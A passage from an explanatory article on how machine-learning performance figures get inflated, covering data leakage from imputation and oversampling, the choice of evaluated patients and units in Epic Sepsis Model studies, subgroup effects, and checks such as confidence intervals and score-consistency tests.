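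This error misled researchers who forecast civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on the subject that tested their models on held-out data and shared complete code and data. Four of them claimed that complex models such as random forests clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. In one, the leakage came from columns that were stand-ins for the outcome, and in the other three it came from imputation.

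In a 2016 paper, Muchlinski and colleagues trained a random forest on an existing dataset of countries and years, and tested it on a separate set of their own. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which they did not mention, and 70 of its 90 columns were empty. To fill in the missing values, they combined the two sets and ran rfImpute, a program that needs the outcome of every row.

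The program learned from the training data how each column differed between war and peace. It then filled the empty cells in each test row according to that row's own outcome. A test row labelled "peace" received values typical of peace, so the random forest could classify it just by detecting those values.

The random forest's most important variable was agricultural exports as a share of the economy. In the original training data, the recorded values for war and peace overlapped considerably. The values filled in by rfImpute separated the two groups completely, and most of the peaceful cases fell within a narrow range. A random forest, unlike logistic regression, can isolate such a range, so the leak also favoured the forest in the paper's main comparison.

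Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect with a simulation. They generated equal numbers of war and peace cases with a single predictor, which had a mean of 1 for war and 0 for peace, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Even with complete data, no rule can classify more than about 69% of the cases correctly. If 95% of the values are missing at random, a model tested without leakage can do little better than 51%, because most cases have no value to base a prediction on. But when they used rfImpute to fill the gaps in the training and test data together, accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

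In the other two papers, Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) did not impute any values themselves. They downloaded the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, then split it into training and test rows. The filled cells already contained information about the outcomes, so the split came too late. Far fewer values were missing in this dataset, about 17%, but the damage was still large.

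| Paper | Best complex model, reported AUROC | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported AUROC | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In Wang's paper, the complex model's advantage over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other two papers, logistic regression did better than the complex model. It also did better, at 0.80 against 0.77, when Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, as a real forecast would require.

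The corrected figures also have weaknesses. For the first paper, they describe performance on a test set that is still almost empty, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend using such data. For the other two, Kapoor and Narayanan ran rfImpute separately on the training and test rows. This stops information from passing between the sets, but rfImpute still requires the test outcomes to fill the test rows. Kapoor and Narayanan note a different reason these results may be upper bounds. A forecaster may have to predict one case at a time and so cannot fill a whole batch together. For both reasons, the true performance of the complex models is more likely to be lower than these results than higher.

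Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by reviewing the code that accompanied the papers. Nobody could have found them by reading the papers themselves. Wang's paper was itself a critique of the one by Muchlinski and colleagues, and Neunhoeffer and Sternberg published another, but none of these critics noticed the imputation. Muchlinski and colleagues then released revised code that still contained it.

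### Oversampling before the split

Copying or synthesising rare cases before the split puts test cases into the training data. If the invented hospital copied its 600 cases of deterioration until there were 19,400 and then held out a random fifth of the rows for testing, each copy in the test set would have about 25 identical copies in the training data. A model that had memorised those patients would appear to predict their deterioration.

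SMOTE has a similar effect because it places each synthetic case between two real ones, its "parents". If a fifth of the rows go into the test set, the chance that both parents of a synthetic case are in the training set is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The other 36% of synthetic training cases have at least one parent in the test set. Synthetic cases also end up in the test set, and about 96% of those have at least one parent in the training set.

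Vandewiele and colleagues used random data to show how strong the effect can be. They generated 10,000 rows of five random numbers and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. A classifier had an AUROC of 0.49 without SMOTE and 0.48 with SMOTE applied only to the training data, both equivalent to guessing. When they applied SMOTE before the split, the AUROC was 0.95.

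Balancing these data requires adding 8,000 synthetic cases to the 1,000 real positives, so about 89% of the positive cases in the test set are synthetic. Each real positive forms a cluster with the roughly eight synthetic cases generated from it, most of which are in the training data. The classifier can therefore do well on the test set just by learning where these clusters are.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, separated the effect of preprocessing order from that of SMOTE. The data describe 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, 26.5% of whom left. Roy trained ten kinds of model on 15 random splits, varying the order of preprocessing and correcting the class imbalance with either SMOTE or class weights. The average accuracy and F1 score (for customers who left) were as follows.

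| Correction for imbalance | Order | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | after the split | 0.768 | 0.579 |
| SMOTE | before the split | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Class weights | correct order | 0.766 | 0.570 |
| Class weights | same wrong order | 0.767 | 0.572 |

With class weights, the wrong order affected only the rescaling of the columns and made no difference, which agrees with Sharma's result for rescaling. Class weights create no new rows, so they cannot carry a test customer into the training data.

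Part of SMOTE's apparent gain comes from class balance rather than memorised customers. When Roy applied SMOTE before splitting the data, the test set became balanced too, and F1 rises with prevalence even if the model stays the same. The correct results imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 83%, which would give an F1 score of about 0.68 on a balanced test set. Class balance alone therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 26 points by which F1 rose.

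The change in balance explains nearly all of the rise in logistic regression's F1 score. The score went from 0.63 to 0.78, and by the same calculation a balanced test set alone would have raised it to about 0.77. Logistic regression is too simple to memorise many individual customers, but the neural network can, and it gained 30 points.

The rise in accuracy from 0.77 to 0.84 understates the effect of the leak. At the same sensitivity and specificity, a balanced test set would have lowered accuracy to about 0.71, so the leak added around 13 points rather than 7.

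### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

Vandewiele and colleagues focused mainly on a public dataset with one uterine recording from each of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. They found 24 machine-learning studies of these data. Many reported near-perfect predictions, although doctors still find preterm birth very hard to predict.

Eleven of the studies seemed to have oversampled before the split. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the models from these eleven, using similar columns and the same kinds of model and oversampling, and ran them with oversampling both before and after the split. The table shows the six studies that reported AUROC for the full set of recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more synthetic cases where the rare class is hardest to recognise.

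| Model and oversampling | Reported AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampled before the split | Rebuilt, oversampled after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost (a boosting method), SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
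| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Across all eleven studies, the correct order gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.62. Four of the studies had reported accuracy instead of AUROC, with values from 83% to 97.1%. Always predicting "term" is 87% accurate on the original recordings but only 50% accurate on a balanced test set, so a reader who does not know the order of the steps cannot tell which baseline applies.

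Vandewiele and colleagues inferred the error from these results, since they did not have the original code for every step. The inference is convincing because they chose the most favourable option wherever a paper left out a detail, and still came close to the published figures only with the steps in the wrong order. They also found that eight of the remaining studies had tested their models on a selected subset of the recordings, and two had cut recordings into segments, which can put parts of the same recording in both the training and test data.

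A later benchmark of the same 300 recordings, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji, 2026), found no useful predictive signal. Adetunji trained a logistic regression on 92 columns calculated from measurements supplied with the dataset, such as the strength and main frequency of the electrical signal. Every step that learned from data, including median imputation, used only the training rows. The AUROC was 0.493, with a published 95% interval of 0.467 to 0.520. That interval looks too narrow, because with only 38 preterm births a standard formula gives about 0.39 to 0.59. The result is compatible with a weak predictive signal, but not with the near-perfect figures.

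Another kind of model may do better. In *Predicting preterm births from electrohysterogram recordings via deep learning*, Goldsztejn and Nehorai (2023) gave a neural network the frequencies in each recording over time instead of a few summary measurements. They used 159 recordings made after the 26th week, one per mother, from this dataset and a smaller one. The network reached an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.78 when they added clinical information such as the mother's age and whether she smoked. Clinical information alone gave 0.65.

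They filled in missing values and rescaled columns using only the training rows, and used class weights instead of synthetic cases. The later stage of pregnancy doesn't explain the difference from Adetunji's result either, since the logistic regression did no better on the later recordings, with an AUROC of 0.469. The network may have used information in the recordings that the 92 columns leave out.

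But some test information probably reached the network through its design. Goldsztejn and Nehorai compared several types of network and adjusted settings such as the learning rate by cross-validation on the same 159 mothers, then reported the best version. They repeated the final evaluation with 20 new random splits, so the design could not suit just one split, but it could still suit these particular mothers, who were in every split. Only 30 of them gave birth preterm, so chance results in a few cases could have determined which design scored best. Neither paper has results that show how much of the gap between 0.49 and 0.74 comes from a better model and how much from this selection. Testing the finished network, unchanged, on recordings from other mothers would help to separate the two.

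## Which cases the headline figure counts

Even a test without leakage can give a misleading figure, because researchers also choose which cases to count. The evaluated population is the set of cases that enter the confusion matrix. The unit of evaluation is what each entry stands for, such as a whole hospital stay or a single score. A subgroup is a part of the population that can have its own figures, such as patients over 69.

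In the invented hospital, suppose 40 of the 120 patients Model A missed deteriorated before it had scored them. A researcher could reasonably exclude them, since the model had no chance to warn anyone. Sensitivity then rises from 60% to 69% (180 of 260), but the ward still gets no alarm for those 40 patients.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a good real example because several research groups have tested it in different ways. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies the model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the threshold for an alert.

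### Version 1 and the timing of its scores

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, in 2018. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could mean only that a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations in Michigan got 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened.

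Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed that results depend heavily on which scores the researcher counts. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 4.9% of them with sepsis. For each patient they took the highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
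|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, when a prediction is no longer useful. The second row still overstates how well the model predicts sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that followed such orders, the model did no better than guessing.

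Some of that last drop occurs because an earlier cutoff leaves any model with less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used only facts such as vital signs, nursing scores and age, and no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Epic's larger drop suggests that version 1 relied on doctors' suspicions, but much of the decline probably comes from having to predict earlier.

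Whether an alert counts as true also depends on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 raised an alert in 7,183. If an alert is true whenever the patient has sepsis at any time during the stay, 2,253 were true and the PPV was 31.4%, but half of those 2,253 alerts came after sepsis had begun. If sepsis has to occur within six hours after the alert, only 550 were true and the PPV was 7.6%. The narrower window changed 1,703 alerts from true to false with no change to the model.

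### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. They counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics and the patient's organ function worsened at around the same time. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). The accuracy figures below follow from that sensitivity, the specificity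 and the prevalence.

| Health system | Prevalence | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | PPV | Implied accuracy | Accuracy of never alerting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 82% | 95.9% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 86% | 93.6% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 93% | 96.5% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 95% | 98.2% |

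At MetroHealth, the model is about 95% accurate, but never alerting would be 98% accurate. The model is below this majority baseline at all four sites because most of its alerts are false. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC and accuracy of the four, but an alert is more likely to be correct in Oregon, where sepsis is over three times as common.

The thresholds matter to any hospital that copies its settings from another. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while at Emory a threshold of 37 caught the same share. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Every site retrained the model, so these results also don't show how it would perform without retraining.

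Wong and colleagues found that version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 still performed well when they moved the deadline forward to a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

The comparison slightly favours version 2, because its alerts were live while version 1 ran silently. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

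### Adding patients who are easy to classify

The same product did much better at MetroHealth than in Michigan, which Wong and colleagues attribute to differences between the patients. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, where patients have more complex conditions and sepsis more often begins late in the stay. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, where they seem easier to predict.

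Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how strong this effect can be within one organisation. They ran a locally trained version 2 of the sepsis prediction model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases.

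The overall figure is higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. About half of the pairs AUROC compares here consist of a sepsis patient admitted through the emergency department and someone who went home without sepsis. Most people who go home are much less ill, so those pairs are easy to rank. AUROC therefore depends on how varied the patients are.

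Both figures are correct. The 0.89 is relevant to a hospital that wants to screen everyone who walks in, and the 0.75 to one that wants alerts only for admitted patients. The choice of test cases had a similar effect on the farm network, where a random forest's performance fell from near-perfect to chance level once Galal withheld normal traffic from one device.

The headline figure also depends on how a positive case is defined. When Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same encounters, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the sepsis model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The model did best on the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, although it was trained on a different one.

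### Patients with no blood count

Wong and colleagues had to leave out some patients because a value was missing. In Epic's internal tests, version 2's scores varied widely during the first hour for patients who didn't yet have a complete blood count, a routine test of the cells in the blood, so Epic recommends discarding those scores. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before any blood count was available, therefore had no usable score before onset. They made up 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% in Michigan.

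Excluding these patients is fair in a study of how well the scores predict sepsis, since they had no valid scores to assess. But the 60% sensitivity describes only the remaining patients. If a hospital counts the excluded patients as missed, sensitivity at the same thresholds falls to roughly 54% at Emory, 51% in Oregon, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% in Michigan. The headline figures also don't measure whether doctors recognised sepsis in the excluded patients without help, which would determine how much the gap matters.

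The exclusion also removed only patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis who lacked an early blood count stayed in the study, represented by their later scores. In Michigan, the exclusion lowered the prevalence of sepsis from 5.9% to 4.1%.

How many patients are excluded depends partly on how fast the hospital draws and analyses blood. If the laboratory slowed down, more patients would develop sepsis before they had a usable score, but the AUROC could stay the same because the evaluation excludes them. Wong and colleagues also removed these patients from the results for version 1, to compare the two versions on the same cases. Version 1 doesn't have the first-hour restriction, so it may have given useful warnings for some of these patients, which the comparison would leave out.

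A model that needs every column filled in can exclude far more people. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts pancreatic cancer within 18 months from five columns: age, abdominal pain, weight change, long-term blood sugar and the change in a liver enzyme. Of 350,677 patients, only 40,300 had values for all five, including 49 of the 253 who developed the cancer.

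Suppose doctors investigate the patients with roughly the highest 1% of scores. Among patients with complete records, the retrained model found 9 of the 49 cancers, a sensitivity of 18% with a PPV of 2.7%. When Chen and colleagues filled the gaps by predicting each missing value from other columns, the model could score everyone and found 52 of the 253 cancers, a sensitivity of 21% with a PPV of 1.8%. The version without imputation found fewer than 4% of all the cancers, despite its similar sensitivity and higher PPV, because it could not score most of the people who developed one.

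### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient who stays for a day receives about a hundred sepsis scores. Researchers can reduce these to one result per patient or judge each prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both with the same data in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used version 2 of the model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%) of those stays. The alert threshold was 25, and staff didn't see the scores.

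For the patient-level analysis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for those who didn't. For the prediction-level analysis, they started two hours after admission and, every hour, took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the results separately for each hour of the stay, then averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

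The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means the number of false alerts for every true one rose from about 6 to about 24.

Counting patients suits a decision that the hospital makes once per stay, such as adding someone to a watchlist. The result is easy to understand, and a patient who stays for weeks counts the same as one who stays overnight. But ten false alarms for the same patient count as one. Tuttle and colleagues also object that the method uses knowledge of the outcome to choose which score to count. The results omit a false alarm raised two days before sepsis because it falls outside the eight-hour window. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm because they typically stayed 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

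Counting predictions is closer to what a nurse experiences, since alerts arrive one at a time and the nurse doesn't know what will happen next. Every prediction is also judged by the same criterion, whether sepsis begins within eight hours. However, the eight-hour window is a choice, and an alert nine hours before onset counts as false. In Michigan, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 2% when sepsis had to follow within 4 hours, 3% within 12 hours and 13% when it could occur at any time in the rest of the stay. Long stays also dominate the count. The typical patient had 93 scores in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

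Accuracy can rise while the other measures fall. With a four-hour window, Michigan's AUROC fell from 0.82 per patient to 0.75 per prediction, and its PPV fell from 13% to 2%. But its implied accuracy rose from 82% to about 96%, because nearly every 15-minute interval passes without sepsis and the model usually raises no alert.

The drop at Tufts is larger than in the other studies. Across four sites, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 per patient and 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction with a four-hour window. Dutta and colleagues found 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour window. The hour-by-hour averaging at Tufts may explain part of the difference. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so pooling predictions from different hours raises the AUROC. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour removes this effect. The 0.62 therefore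 comes from a stricter test than the other figures and reflects more than the change from counting patients to counting predictions.

Hospitals often mute alerts for several hours after one has fired. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, which then mutes the later, correct alert. Testing the raw scores can't reveal this problem, because it comes from how the hospital uses them.

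### Subgroups behind the average

At Tufts, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but the figure varied widely with age.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 | 90% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 | 68% |

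The model is most accurate for the youngest patients, although it missed 35 of the 54 cases in that group, and least accurate for the oldest, although it caught two-thirds of theirs. Comparing the groups by accuracy would therefore lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that the model is best at detecting cases in young patients.

The sensitivity for young patients is based on few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 49%. Even the upper end is well below the sensitivity for patients over 69.

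A model can have unequal sensitivity across groups without being faulty. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a single threshold will usually catch a smaller share of cases in a group where the illness is rare, because fewer of its patients reach a high risk. The AUROC of 0.87 shows that the model ranks young patients well, so a lower threshold for them would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the real risk among young patients who score just below the current threshold, which the table doesn't give.

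Patients over 69 account for about a quarter of the stays but 61% of the false alarms. The AUROC for this group is 0.75, so no threshold will separate positive from negative cases as well as one can among younger patients.

The results at Tufts were similar for men and women and broadly similar across racial groups. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared AUROCs, and the AUROC for patients under 34 at Tufts does not show that the alert misses most of the sepsis cases in that group.

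A high AUROC in a subgroup can also mislead. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which patients will still be using opioids long after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although fewer than 5% of the 24,040 patients were Black. This surprised the researchers, who expected worse data and worse access to care to make predictions for Black patients less reliable.

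They then matched each Black patient with one or two White patients who were similar in characteristics such as age, pain and other illnesses. The AUROC for the matched White patients was 0.88 to 0.89, so the gap shrank by roughly a third to a half. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but matching also left far fewer White patients, so this is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared. Black patients in the study varied more in their predicted risk, which makes ranking easier, as it did when Dutta and colleagues included people who went home, so the higher AUROC doesn't show that the model serves Black patients better.

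### How imputation changes the gaps between groups

Missing values can affect subgroups differently because hospitals don't test everyone equally. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) studied 36,296 intensive-care patients and found fewer test orders on the first day for Black patients, women and people with public insurance. The paper acknowledges that differences in illness might explain this.

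The logistic regressions predicted death in the following week from 67 laboratory tests and differed only in how missing results were filled in. The AUROC was 0.748 with median imputation, 0.742 with MICE, and 0.738 with Group MICE, which also uses the patient's group to predict the missing values. A designer who looked only at these averages would see no reason to prefer one method.

Jeanselme and colleagues then supposed that a hospital could give extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Compared with MICE, Group MICE halved the priority given to Black patients. Among patients who died, it also doubled the gap between Black patients and others in the share the model failed to prioritise, to the disadvantage of Black patients. Yet Group MICE gave the smallest such gap between men and women.

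Simulations helped explain why no method was always fairest. Each simulated population had 10,100 people, only 100 of them in the minority group, and the disease presented differently in each group. When minority patients lacked test results because of poor access to care, the minority group's AUROC was about 0.1 higher with Group MICE than with MICE, with almost no difference in the overall AUROC. When results were missing because testing guidelines suited only the majority, MICE worked better.

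Missing indicators were no more reliable. Adding them to Group MICE raised the overall AUROC on the intensive-care data to 0.786, the highest result. In the simulations, they helped the minority group when doctors recorded only abnormal results, but harmed it when data were missing because of poor access to care. To tell which situation applies, a designer needs to know how the hospital decides whom to test.

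The size of the effects on real patients is uncertain, because Jeanselme and colleagues tested the models on only a tenth of one dataset. But other work supports the general finding. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes experiments by Caton and colleagues on three benchmark datasets, in which an imputation method's effect on fairness depended on the classifier used with it. In the pancreatic cancer study, Chen and colleagues found that predicted risks were least reliable for Black patients. One imputation method, which fills the gaps in new records by combining them with the original training data, made the predictions for these patients more reliable. But it was the slowest of the three methods they tried and had the lowest overall performance after retraining, so a hospital that chose a method by overall performance would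 have rejected it.

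## Checks that expose an inflated figure

The first two checks in this table require only the published paper and a calculator. The next three require the data or the trained model, and the last two require retraining the model.

| Fault | Cheapest check | Result that should alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy mostly reflects the common class | Compare it with the majority baseline on the same test set | It is below the baseline or only slightly above it |
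| Positive cases are more common in the test set than in real use | Recalculate PPV at the prevalence expected in use | Far more false alarms per true one than the paper implies |
| A column reveals the class | Train a small decision tree on each column alone | One column does about as well as the full model, and nobody can explain why |
| The model learns from who was tested | Train a model on the missing indicators alone | It comes close to the full model |
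| The model treats untested patients as safe | Blank a value in positive cases that the model flags | Many of the alarms disappear |
| Preprocessing used the test rows | Refit every step inside each fold | The score falls by more than it varies between random splits |
| Test rows are too similar to training rows | Split by patient, site or device | The score falls sharply |

A failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is faulty. Model A is less accurate than the never-alarm rule and still useful, so failing the baseline check means only that accuracy is poor evidence about the model. A single column may separate the classes because it measures the disease itself. A lower score at a new hospital may mean that its patients are harder to classify.

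Passing a check does not prove safety either. Training on one column at a time misses columns that reveal the class only in combination. It also missed the partial leak in Edge-IIoTset's request method column, which showed up in Galal's measure of token purity. A perfect score from a weak classifier is another warning sign. Refitting inside each fold covers only the steps the designer runs, so it would not have helped Colaresi and Mahmood, who downloaded data in which other researchers had already filled in the missing values.

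How researchers should split the data depends on what they want to claim. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of tissue samples in which the researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but put different observations of the same patient in the training and test sets. A dialysis clinic that will use its model only on patients it already treats could fairly test it on those patients' later records.

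### Two checks on the 10,000 stays

Suppose the invented hospital creates Model B by adding a missing indicator for lactate to Model A. Model B has an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold of 10%, it flags 190 of the 300 patients who deteriorated and 490 patients who did not. All 680 flagged patients had a lactate result.

The designer first trains a model on the missing indicator alone. It gives all tested patients the same high score and all other patients the same low score. Among all pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the model ranks 74.4% correctly (0.93 × 0.80) and 1.4% wrongly (0.07 × 0.20), and the other 24.2% are ties. AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so it is 0.744 + 0.121, or 0.865.

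A model without access to a patient's age or heart rate therefore performs close to Model B. This is a good reason to test Model B on stays from before and after a change in testing policy. It doesn't show that most of Model B's performance would disappear under a new policy, because doctors order lactate tests partly in response to signs that are also in the table.

The designer then blanks the lactate result of the 190 patients whom Model B flagged correctly. Suppose a missing lactate divides the odds of deterioration by 53, as it did when the indicator was the only column. The alarm threshold is a risk of 10%, or odds of 0.11, so a patient stays above it only if the original odds were at least 5.9, a risk of about 85%. If 15 of the 190 had scores that high, the other 175 alarms disappear and sensitivity drops from 63% to 5%.

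A broken lactate analyser would do the same to every patient. If only 2 of the 490 false alarms remained, Model B's accuracy would rise from 94.0% to 97.1%, even though it would miss almost every true case.

Blanking creates patients who hardly exist, such as someone with a heart rate of 130 and no blood tests. The result therefore shows how the model would behave during a breakdown or before a doctor orders the test, but not how ill real untested patients are. The designer should also blank tests as a group when doctors order them together. In the South Korean hospital, lactate and blood pH were missing at almost the same rates, so a model could infer from a missing pH that lactate was not ordered either. Blanking lactate alone would then hide how much the model relied on whether doctors ordered the tests.

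### Uncertainty when positives are rare

If a model finds 12 of the 20 positive cases in a test set, its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. One standard formula for the interval, due to Wilson, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of positive cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

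| Positives found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 180 of 300 (Model A) | 60% | 54% to 65% |

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of positive cases, so even a huge test set can leave sensitivity uncertain. Suppose a test set of 10,000 hospital stays includes only 20 positive cases, and the model's measured sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 95%. Accuracy is then 94.9%, with a narrow confidence interval of 94.5% to 95.3%, but the hospital can't tell whether the model misses a fifth or three-fifths of its deteriorating patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 positive cases, or some 12,300 stays at 3% prevalence.

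AUROC has the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan examined a civil-war forecast by Blair and Sambanis (2020) that had a reported AUROC of 0.85 but only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set. They measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random, with replacement, from the original rows and recalculates the score for each. The 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

Blair and Sambanis reported that their model, whose columns they chose from theories of conflict, did better than the baseline models. Kapoor and Narayanan tested it against four of these baselines and found no statistically significant differences (p = 0.14 to 0.34), even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Of the 12 civil-war papers with complete code and data, nine compared models without giving a significance test or measure of uncertainty.

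Even the interval of 0.66 to 0.95 may be too narrow, because the bootstrap only resamples the same 11 outbreaks. When a dataset has repeated scores for the same patients, researchers should resample whole patients, because scores from one patient are not independent. An interval also reflects only chance variation, so a model with leaked labels can have a very high score and a very narrow interval.

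### Testing whether reported scores are possible

Some published scores are arithmetically impossible. With 20 positive cases, for example, sensitivity has to be a multiple of 5%, so a reported 62% can't be right. Accuracy also has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, because it is a weighted average of the two.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this idea into a general test, available as a free Python package. If a test set has P positive and N negative cases, the true positives must be a whole number from 0 to P and the true negatives a whole number from 0 to N. The program looks for a pair of these counts that reproduces all the reported scores after rounding. If there is none, either the scores or the description of the test set must be wrong.

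In one example, the test set has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases. The reported accuracy is 0.6801, the F1 score is 0.4004, and 94.01% of the unflagged cases are negative. Of about six million possible pairs of true positive and true negative counts, two fit these scores: 743 true positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. If the accuracy were 0.6811 instead, or the test set had 1,100 positives, no pair would fit.

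Cross-validation makes this harder because researchers often calculate each score for every fold and report the average. The program has to find whole numbers for all the folds at once, which it can do for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy. If the paper doesn't state how many positives were in each fold, the program tries every possible way of dividing them among the folds.

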